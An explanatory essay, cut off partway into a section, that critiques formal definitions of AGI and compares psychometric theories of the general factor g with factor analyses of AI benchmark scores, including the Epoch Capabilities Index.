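The transfer axiom compares two copies of a system, only one of which has practised on tasks drawn from μ. On newly drawn tasks, the practised copy's average score must be higher by at least a set margin. The other axioms cover learning within a task, combining tasks, coping with small changes to tasks, pursuing goals, using tools, judging one's own chance of success and obeying constraints.

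Majumdar intends the transfer axiom to exclude a mere collection of separate skills, but it does not always do so. Suppose a system practises on 100 random draws from 100 equally likely tasks. Because some tasks repeat, the draws will include about 63 different ones on average. A system that learned those 63 as completely separate skills would still improve its average score on new draws, because they come from the same 100 tasks. The axiom tests for transfer only if the task family is so large that the test tasks are very unlikely to be repeats. Even then, it requires that learning some tasks improve performance on others, which many mechanisms together could achieve as well as one.

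#### Relativity

According to Majumdar's relativity theorem, a system can satisfy the definition under one distribution and fail it under another. The proof picks one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, then uses two distributions, each with all its weight on one of these tasks. The proof has a gap because two of the axioms require practice or tools to improve the score, which a high score on a task does not guarantee. A better-chosen example would probably fill the gap.

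Distributions that contain only one task are also an odd basis for a theorem about generality. Majumdar describes the breadth axiom as ruling out competence in a single domain, but Stockfish satisfies it if μ puts all its weight on chess. The example of the calculator that can do most of the jobs in one office but few in the next makes the same point with more realistic task lists.

The weights matter much less for a system with few weaknesses. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average that any choice of weights can produce is the system's score on its worst task. A system that scores at least 0.7 on every task will therefore average at least 0.7 whatever the weights, so "scores at least 0.7 on every task in the list" is a usable definition of AGI that needs no weights. Majumdar draws the opposite conclusion from the theorem, that no threshold on average performance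 can define AGI for all distributions at once. The 0.7 definition is very strict, and it still depends on the list, the scoring rule and the budget.

#### Fragility

Majumdar also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes to the task distribution can make a system lose its status as an AGI. The proof moves some weight from all the tasks to one that the system fails. It works only when the share of weight moved is larger than the tolerated failure rate. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, it covers only shifts of more than 5 per cent, which are not arbitrarily small.

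How large a shift a system can withstand depends on its present failure rate. Suppose it fails on 2 per cent of the weight and the breadth axiom allows 5 per cent. Moving 3 per cent of the weight can raise the failure rate to 5 per cent at most, so the system still satisfies the axiom. Only a system exactly at the limit could fail after an arbitrarily small change. Real changes in use can easily exceed 3 per cent, for instance when a company sells a product in a new country, but this is an empirical claim that the theory does not establish.

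A proof about robustness contains a similar mistake. The robustness axiom allows a change, such as rewording the tasks, to hurt performance on a small share of them. The proof counts any harm as a violation, which is correct only if the permitted share is zero. If the permitted share is 5 per cent and rewording hurts performance on 1 per cent of tasks, the system satisfies the axiom, but the proof would count it as violating the axiom.

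Another of the theorems limits the expected difference between a system's average on n practice tasks and its average on new ones to √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained system depends on the particular practice tasks. A small I makes this difference small, so practice results are a better guide to performance on new tasks. Majumdar mistakenly concludes the opposite, that good practice results cannot reliably establish broad transfer when I is small.

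#### Perfect certificates

Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no computer program can certify AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out any procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If AGI is a property of behaviour, no certifier can always give the right answer.

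A certifier can still be useful if it sometimes answers "don't know" or handles only certain kinds of programs. A tester can also use a random sample of tasks to estimate how often a system fails.

It is also doubtful whether Rice's theorem applies to all the systems Majumdar has in mind. The theorem depends on the fact that no method can always tell which programs run forever, but Majumdar's systems have to stay within a budget. If the budget limits the running time and there is a finite list of tasks with computable scores, a certifier can in principle run the system on every task and add up the results, though this might take far too long in practice.

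Majumdar also argues that an AI cannot improve itself by certifying that its successors are AGIs, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors. But an AI could select successors by their test results without a perfect certificate, much as companies select new models now. Forecasters can also specify a test. Khoja, for example, gave odds that some system would score 95 on a published list of ten abilities by a certain date, so that forecast can turn out right or wrong.

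The faulty proofs do not undermine the definition. Someone who calls a system general without naming the tasks, weights, scoring rule and budget leaves out information that could change whether the system counts as general, though for some systems any reasonable choice gives the same answer.

### Separating generality from capability

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) replace the list of weights with a scale of difficulty. Any system with limited resources will fail at some level of difficulty, so they call a system fully general if it can do all the tasks up to some level, even if that level is low.

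For each difficulty h, let ψ(h) be the share of tasks that the system solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

Let H be the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, with every level of difficulty counted equally. The spread S and the generality Γ are then

S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)) and Γ = 1/S.

The formula works because if a system solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none above it, the average difficulty H of the tasks it solves is Ψ/2. Then 2H − Ψ is zero, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. If the system instead misses some easy tasks and solves some harder ones, H rises and the generality falls.

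Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised score from −1 to 1, which avoids the infinity. The table shows both versions for three imaginary systems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

| What the system solves | Capability Ψ | Average difficulty H | Spread S | Generality Γ | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
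| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

All three systems have a capability of 5 and would average 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of tasks at every level. Only the system that solves every task up to level 5 is fully general. The one that solves half the tasks at every level might know all of algebra but no law.

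The system that solves only the hardest tasks is a good check on rival formulas. The measure in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* depends on how much results vary among tasks of equal difficulty. This system's results do not vary at any level of difficulty, so it would count as perfectly general. Dhar and colleagues present their formula as following the 2021 paper, but it measures how widely the difficulties of the solved tasks spread around their average, so a system that solves the easiest half of the tasks gets the same generality as one that solves the hardest half.

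An advantage of the 2021 metric is that it can describe a single system, whereas a general factor describes how scores vary within a group. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 496 people on 23 mazes in which the aim was to collect as many dots as possible. The average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13 per cent of people scored below 0, which means they did worse on the easier mazes. The correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03, so the two were separate on this test.

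Capability and generality also differed in puzzles that ask for a missing letter in a series. Two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable because they could solve some difficult series of that type, but they were less general than most of the people tested because they failed on easy series that followed other patterns.

A system's measured capability and generality depend on the scale of difficulty. Testers can base that scale on features of the task, such as the size of a maze, or on how many other systems fail. If they use other systems' failures, the result again depends on which systems they include. Scales based on the tasks themselves can also produce different results, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found with 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belonged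 to other species, and a neural network was the most capable program. When they rated difficulty by how many questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower, the most capable program was one that separates the species with straight boundaries. The most general program also changed.

A single scale also has to cover very different tasks. Someone must decide which legal question is as hard as a given algebra problem, and tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for machines. Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a separate scale for each kind of demand, and they again define ability as the area under a curve. If a tester spaces the levels of a scale differently, a system that solves everything up to some difficulty remains fully general, but the generality values of other systems change.

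The metric also depends on the tester's choice of tasks. With equal numbers of algebra and law questions at every level, the system that solves all the algebra and none of the law solves half the tasks. If the tester replaces four-fifths of the law questions with algebra questions of the same difficulty, the system will solve 90 per cent at every level. Its capability rises from 5 to 9 and its generality from 0.20 to 0.33, although the system has not changed. The normalised score stays at 0, as it would even for a system that solved 99 per cent of the tasks at every level. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend extending the scale until every system fails, which would give the 99 per cent system an appropriately high score, but the tester would still have to decide how much law to include.

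## What correlated test scores show about human intelligence

A test's mix of algebra and law questions matters less when people take it, because people who are good at one subject tend to be good at the other. Psychologists have measured this tendency for more than a century and agree that it exists, but they disagree about what causes it.

### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Suppose three pupils score 40, 50 and 60 in French and 40, 60 and 50 in maths. The average is 50 in both subjects, so their distances from the average are −10, 0 and 10 in French, and −10, 10 and 0 in maths. If x and y are a pupil's distances in the two subjects, the correlation is

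r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²),

which here is 100 / √(200 × 200) = 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together in this way. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.5, two-thirds of the people who are above average in French are also above average in maths.

In *"General Intelligence"*, the psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) compared boys at a preparatory school on classics, French, English, maths, musical talent and the ability to tell two similar notes apart. All 15 correlations were positive, from 0.40 between musical talent and telling notes apart to 0.83 between classics and French. Musical talent was more closely related to classics than to telling notes apart. The main result came from only 22 boys, but the pattern has held up. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) report in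 *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* that the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies and found positive correlations in all of them, including studies by people who had denied that there was a general factor.

Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. It is a tendency with many exceptions. For instance, the best musician in Spearman's school was far from the top of the class.

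### How a general factor comes out of the scores

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. The analyst first rescales the tests so that each has one unit of variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Ten tests then have ten units between them. If they are all uncorrelated, no weighted sum can capture more than one unit, or 10 per cent. If they are perfectly correlated, a single sum captures everything. For n tests that all correlate with one another at r, the share of the first principal component is

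(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one, including measurement error. In mental tests, the largest shared factor is called the general factor, or *g*, and a test's correlation with *g* is called its loading.

The first principal component of Spearman's six measures accounts for about 68 per cent of the variance, partly because four of them are school subjects. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical range of 40 to 60 per cent for intelligence tests, and Carroll's figure was around 40 per cent. *g* therefore does not account for a large part of the differences between people's scores.

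The biologist Stephen Jay Gould dismissed *g* as a necessary product of the statistical method, but Deary and colleagues say he was wrong. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the more careful objection that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, algebra guarantees a first factor on which every test has a positive loading. But the algebra does not guarantee that the correlations will be positive, or that the factor will be large. If ten tests correlated with one another at 0.1, their first component would account for only 19 per cent of the total variance.

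Shalizi also gives the example of cars, whose price, engine size, weight, length and horsepower all load positively on one factor. This factor roughly measures how big a car is. It is a useful description, but it isn't a physical part of the car.

### Carroll's hierarchy and the choice of tests

Spearman thought that each test score depended on *g*, on an ability specific to that test, and on error. If so, scores on different tests should not correlate after accounting for *g*. But he found exceptions himself. Two exercises in Latin had something in common that they did not share with two in French. Researchers later found many more groups of tests that correlated beyond *g* when they used larger collections of tests.

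Carroll's 1993 model has three levels, with *g* above the kinds of broad and narrow abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use in their definition of AGI. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test may have high general ability, be especially good with words, know those particular words, or have had a good day.

A general factor (*g*) would be of little interest if it changed completely with the choice of tests. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) compared the *g* factors from three separately developed batteries, using 42 tests taken by 436 adults. The factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the analysis with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were at least 0.95, except for those involving a battery of only four very similar puzzles, where the lowest was 0.77. In *Are the general factors from different child and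 adolescent intelligence tests the same?* (Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013), three of the correlations exceeded 0.95 and two others were 0.89 and 0.92.

So *g* depends much less on the task list than a calculator's breadth does, provided that the list is varied. However, the near-perfect figures are for estimated factors, from which the analysis has removed much of the error, and people's raw totals would agree less well. Shalizi also points out that psychologists tend to accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, which builds in some of the agreement.

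### Thomson's hundred processes

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same statistics to language models. It distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern in the scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity in the mind that causes the pattern. In 1904, Spearman cautiously attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The later dispute is largely about whether the cause is one function or a group of them.

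Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, argued that Spearman's results were as consistent with no general ability as with one. He used dice to imitate test scores and showed that overlapping samples of many small causes could produce the same pattern.

Imagine that the mind has 100 independent processes, so that being good at one says nothing about being good at another. Each test draws on a random 50 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths. Two tests will share about 25 processes. If every process varies equally between people, the correlation between the tests is

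25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5.

With ten such tests, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55 per cent of the variance, and each of the other nine accounts for about 5 per cent. Factor analysis would put the general factor's share at 50 per cent, because it excludes the variance specific to each test. These results look much like real data, yet the model contains no general ability. There is only about a 9 per cent chance that any of the 100 processes is used in all ten tests.

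The model also reproduces the agreement between test batteries. If the same people took ten new tests, each drawing on its own random half of the processes, their total scores on the two sets would correlate at about 0.91, and the two general factors would correlate at 1.00. The findings of Johnson and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that different batteries measure the same thing, but they do not show that this thing is a single process.

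In one run of a larger simulation by Shalizi, with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, one factor accounted for 47.8 per cent of the variance. The average over 1,000 repetitions was 29 per cent. He says the result shows that the usual evidence cannot establish a single cause, but he does not claim to have disproved one. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary likewise call Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable" in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), although the models give very different accounts of the brain.

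Tredoux (2025) offers a good reply on Spearman's behalf. Thomson assumed that any of his processes, or "bonds", could contribute to any test. Each bond is then a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has divided *g* without explaining it. Tredoux is right that the sum of the bonds is a real quantity and that some people have more of it than others. Correlations among healthy people look the same whether general ability is a sum of many parts or a single part, but damage would have different effects. If a person loses one of the 100 bonds, about five of the ten tests become slightly harder and the rest are unaffected, whereas damage to a single general ability would affect all ten.

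Thomson's model has other weaknesses. He never said what the bonds were, and sampling them at random does not produce the broad abilities in the middle of Carroll's hierarchy. Shalizi notes that its simulated tests fit a single factor too well, passing statistical checks that real intelligence tests fail.

### Abilities that help one another, and processes that overlap

Correlations can also develop as people grow up. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) describe a model called mutualism, which they adapted from equations for interacting species. In this model, each ability grows towards its own limit, and growth in one ability helps others grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means.

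With two abilities, growth stops when

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the final levels, K₁ and K₂ are the limits each ability would have by itself, and m is the strength of the help. Let m be 0.2. A child with limits of 6 in both vocabulary and reasoning ends up at 7.5 in each. A child with limits of 10 in vocabulary and 6 in reasoning ends up at about 11.7 and 8.3, so the advantage in vocabulary has improved the child's reasoning as well. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally across a population, the final levels still correlate at 2m / (1 + m²), or about 0.38.

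*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models* cites some direct evidence for this kind of help, including findings that vocabulary growth improves performance on abstract puzzles and vice versa. The mutualism model also needs only weak links between some of the abilities, which is consistent with the often weak transfer between skills. Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is already stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism should make correlations grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that the premise is wrong. Test scores alone may not distinguish mutualism from a general factor, because a mutualism model with equal links predicts exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

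Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's but more specific about the processes. Some are specific to an area, such as handling words or shapes. Others control attention, for instance by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and many different tests require them. No single process is needed for every question. Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for poor control of attention. If someone has a 90 per cent chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50 per cent chance of managing the attention part, the chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent. Poor control of attention therefore lowers a person's scores on many kinds of test.

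This theory explains Carroll's middle level, because two verbal tests share verbal processes as well as attention. Its main gap, as Conway and colleagues admit, is that it does not yet specify which attention processes matter or how they are related. If there are only three or four, and nearly every test uses most of them, the theory will be fairly similar to the idea of a single general ability.

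### The case that *g* is more than a statistic

Intelligence test scores predict later outcomes better than an arbitrary average probably would, which is a strong reason to take *g* seriously. Deary and colleagues report that scores at 11 have correlated at up to 0.8 with national exam results at 16. People who score 15 IQ points higher in youth have a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of illness and death over the following decades, although the correlation with mortality is only about 0.15 to 0.2, too weak to predict with much accuracy how long any one person will live. The scores are also stable, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between the ages of 11 and about 80.

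But a summary can predict well without a single cause behind it, as Dennett argued. In the example with 100 processes, suppose a job also draws on a random half of them. Any one test would correlate with job performance at 0.5, and the total of all ten tests at about 0.67, because the total covers more of the processes. Shalizi makes the same point with a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks, which he guesses would predict success in life better than IQ does.

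Genetic evidence also does not show whether cognitive tests draw on one shared process or many. Deary and colleagues report that a general genetic factor accounts for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variance across seven cognitive tests. This makes it harder to attribute the positive correlations among test scores to schooling alone. However, genes that affect processes shared by several tests would produce such a factor in either case.

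Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice. If the evidence holds up, it is a good argument against explaining the factor by schooling or by how people design IQ tests, since neither applies to mice. It is weaker evidence for a single mental capacity, because a calm mouse that explores readily may do better at several learning tasks, and the tasks may share processes, as human tests do.

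The absence of a general factor would not rule out a single process either. If everyone had the same learning process to the same degree, it could underlie most of what people can do without contributing to the correlations, which depend on differences between people.

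## How strongly AI benchmark scores rise and fall together

Since 2023, several teams have applied the statistics of intelligence testing to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They all found mostly positive and fairly strong correlations between benchmark scores, but they have reported anywhere from one to eight underlying factors.

### A general factor in 591 models

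Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Because many were near-copies of one another, the researchers kept only 591. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and specialist knowledge. The correlations between test scores were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. In people, the average correlation between cognitive tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50.

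Even with a correlation of 0.73 between two tests, the better of two models on one test will do worse on the other about 24 per cent of the time, if scores follow a bell curve.

The general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower factors beneath it, as in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor did not fit well either. The model that did fit had a general factor, a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. They chose this model after looking at the data, so its good fit does not independently confirm it.

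The correlations are high partly because the tests are very reliable. Some contain thousands of questions, and a model does not get tired or nervous. The six shortest tests had an average correlation of 0.63, lower than the full set but still higher than in people. The tests are also less varied than a good set of tests for people. Nine of the 12 come from MMLU, a single collection of multiple-choice exam questions. However, the other three correlate with one another at an average of 0.74, so the shared source cannot be the whole explanation.

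### Ability, achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence, partly because they had no spatial tests. Another reason is that Gignac and Szodorai had earlier defined intelligence by performance on novel tasks, and benchmark questions may not be novel to a model trained on an enormous amount of text.

They compare this with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that Watson's engineers had designed it for that quiz. He proposed testing computers on new questions written by experts on human intelligence. In the harder version of his challenge, the engineers could not add data or algorithms afterwards.

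High scores on familiar material may show what Gignac and Szodorai call "artificial achievement", much as a history exam shows what a pupil has learned. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether AI benchmark scores reflect achievement or intelligence. Finding a general factor doesn't answer this, because achievement can produce one too. If some children attend school for ten years and others for two, the first group will do better in every subject, even if all the children learn equally fast.

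### Three factors, eight factors and one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in scores. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This is evidence against a single ability that rises or falls as a whole, although the tuned models may have differed from the others in other ways.

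The three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit. The usual minimum is 0.90, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit because their sample was so small. The 27 tasks required estimating 351 correlations from only 29 models.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include everyday language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They help to explain why two models with almost equal ratings from human voters, 1322 and 1316, can have different strengths. But some of the factors are weak. The highest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so that factor explains only about 14 per cent of the variance even in the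 test most closely related to it.

The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found are compatible with a strong general factor. Their method keeps the factors uncorrelated and rotates them to make each one easier to interpret, which divides any variance that all the tests share among the eight instead of putting it in a separate general factor.

Two papers from 2026 found that a single factor accounted for most of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset called WILD, built by giving 65 models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. The largest factor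 accounted for almost 70 per cent of the variance, and up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

Creativity tests gave the highest figure. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of tasks, including writing stories, inventing metaphors and making jokes. They averaged the 67 sets into six domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance. Averaging removes many of the differences between tasks. For example, if 60 tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, their first principal component accounts for 31 per cent of the variance. If we average those tests in groups of ten, the six averages correlate at 0.81, and their first component accounts for 84 per cent. The 81.5 per cent is therefore good evidence that models that are strong in one domain tend to be strong in others, but it doesn't show that individual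 creative tasks are so closely related.

Beaty and colleagues also found that models' creativity scores correlated at 0.55 with a test of reasoning about unfamiliar alphabets and at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge. Creativity in models is therefore related to other abilities but not identical to them. On five tasks that both people and models attempted, creativity was more general among the models than among the people. No model led every domain, though. Kimi K2.5 was the best at creative problem solving but missed the top five in each of the other domains.

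### Why the number of factors varies

The studies used different rules to decide how many factors to keep. A factor's size in this table is the variance it accounts for, with each test's variance set to 1.

| Study | Models | Tests analysed | Rule for keeping factors | Factors suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Larger than in random data | 1 (the final model added a weaker one) |
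| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Best balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Size above 1, and 85 per cent of variance in total | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Larger than in random data | 1 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | Larger than in random data | Up to 3 |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 domain averages | Size above 1, and larger than in random data | 1 |

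Different rules for deciding how many factors to keep can give different answers for the same data. In the creativity study, the largest factor had a size of 4.89 and none of the others exceeded 0.47. Both rules Beaty and colleagues used keep only the largest. A rule that required 85 per cent of the variance would keep two, because the largest accounts for only 81.5 per cent (4.89 out of 6).

Keeping every factor with a size above 1 is also quite lenient when there are many tests and few models. If 60 models had random scores on 44 tests, the largest factor would typically still have a size above 3. Maimon and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the analysis without 30 per cent of the models, and all eight factors reappeared in much the same form. They present eight as a reasonable level of detail for their tests, not as the one correct number.

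A factor can appear only if the set of tests includes some that measure it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because they included tests of predicting text, which Ilić and Gignac did not. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, but scores on the visual pattern puzzles alone correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint that the usual benchmarks miss something.

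A general factor looks stronger if the sample runs from very weak models to very strong ones, and much of that range may come from differences in date and size. Many of the sampled models may also be closely related. Krumdick and colleagues note that most of the thousands of models on a Hugging Face leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same size, but two adaptations of one base model could both stay if their names and scores were different enough. Their 591 models therefore probably provide less independent evidence than 591 people would.

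The best number of factors also depends partly on how much data is available about each model. Krumdick and colleagues tried to predict how models would do on 112 tasks from their answers to a few questions on other tasks. After 16 well-chosen questions, their predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Giving each model a single ability score worked about as well as using several factors until they had around 32 answers per model, after which several factors gave better predictions.

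### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes one general capability and uses it to compare models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50 per cent.

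Ho and colleagues estimate a capability (C) of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 2 and a slope (α) of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31 per cent for GPT-4 and 79 per cent for GPT-5. They use a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best match the real scores. The predictions depend on C and D only through the difference between them, so they fix the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

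The method can compare models that have taken different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. For example, it can compare an old model that took only an easy test with a new one that took only a hard test if a middling model took both. This is useful because few models have taken most of the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

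For simplicity, Ho and colleagues used one number to describe a model's capabilities, and they acknowledge that it cannot capture them fully. Their formula worked fairly well, accounting for an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, though they had used the same scores to fit it. The errors followed a pattern in which Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse at a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

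Correlations between benchmarks also support using a single scale as an approximation. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If capabilities follow a bell curve, two models would swap places about one time in five between tests in the same category and one time in four otherwise, so the subject of a test makes only a modest difference. Some of these correlations come from as few as five models, and two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12 per cent of the time.

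### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after accounting for general capability. The first principal component captured about half the variance in benchmark scores, and the second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

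This component is small, but it bears on why scores rise together. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

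Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding and computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But this is not conclusive either, since training on such data could also improve other abilities. A benchmark that tests something unusual would help to distinguish the two worlds if its scores did not follow general capability. But outsiders do not know what developers included in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model.

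### Putting people on the same scale

A single scale fails when it includes people as well as models. Most people get nearly everything right on some abstract visual puzzles but do no better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. The index cannot reproduce both results because its formula gives a test-taker with a higher C a higher predicted score on every benchmark, so a person with a higher predicted score than a model on the puzzles must also have a higher one on GPQA.

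A late August 2026 extension of the index rates each test-taker on four abilities and lets each benchmark weight them differently. The test-takers include nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. Three of the abilities cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. The fourth reflects mostly older question-and-answer tests, which nobody had given to the latest models. The extension predicts left-out scores much better than a single scale does.

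On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every human level. On long tasks, they were roughly level with a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they were probably better than an average person but worse than experts, though GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 the following month may have changed that. Whether AI is above or below "the human level" therefore depends on the ability being compared.

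The four abilities are less certain than the finding that a single scale fails. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities. To get a consistent set, the analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models were still below an average person on abstract puzzles.

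### What a common factor cannot show about one model

Gignac and Szodorai propose using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the positive correlations between test scores rather than a human level of ability. Under that definition, a group of weak models could show AGI as clearly as a group of strong ones. It would make no sense to ask whether GPT-5 has it, because a correlation between two tests has to be calculated across several models.

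Thomson's overlapping processes can produce a general factor without a general ability, but AI models can show a strong common factor without any overlap. Suppose each of 100 companies sells a product made of 12 separate programs, one for each test. The quality of each program depends on the company's budget and on luck. If differences in budget contribute three times as much variance as luck, the correlation between any two tests is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, slightly higher than the average that Ilić and Gignac found.

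In this example, someone who knows a product's algebra score can guess its law score fairly well, because both depend on the company's budget. But if the company rewrites the algebra program, the law score won't change.

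## Whether the common factor survives corrections for date and size

Newer and larger AI models tend to do better on many different tests. Scores on those tests will therefore correlate in a sample that mixes old models with new ones, or small with large, regardless of how the models work internally.

Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.7 with release date and have nothing else in common. They will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, about as strongly as two cognitive tests do in people. To remove the trend, researchers predict each score from the release date and keep the residual, which is the difference between a model's score and the usual score for its date. In this example the residuals would not correlate.

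Researchers who study animals face the same problem. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports dogs' scores on several tasks, which might have been correlated only because old dogs do worse on all of them. The researchers removed the effect of age, repeated the analysis, and found the same hierarchical structure.

The correction is harder to interpret for AI. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that scores rise with release date partly because of real progress. If developers found a better way to train a general ability, correcting for date would remove some of that ability's effect on the scores. A smaller factor after the correction therefore does not prove that the original was spurious. A factor that survives may reflect something else that models share, such as similar training data.

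### Removing the effect of size

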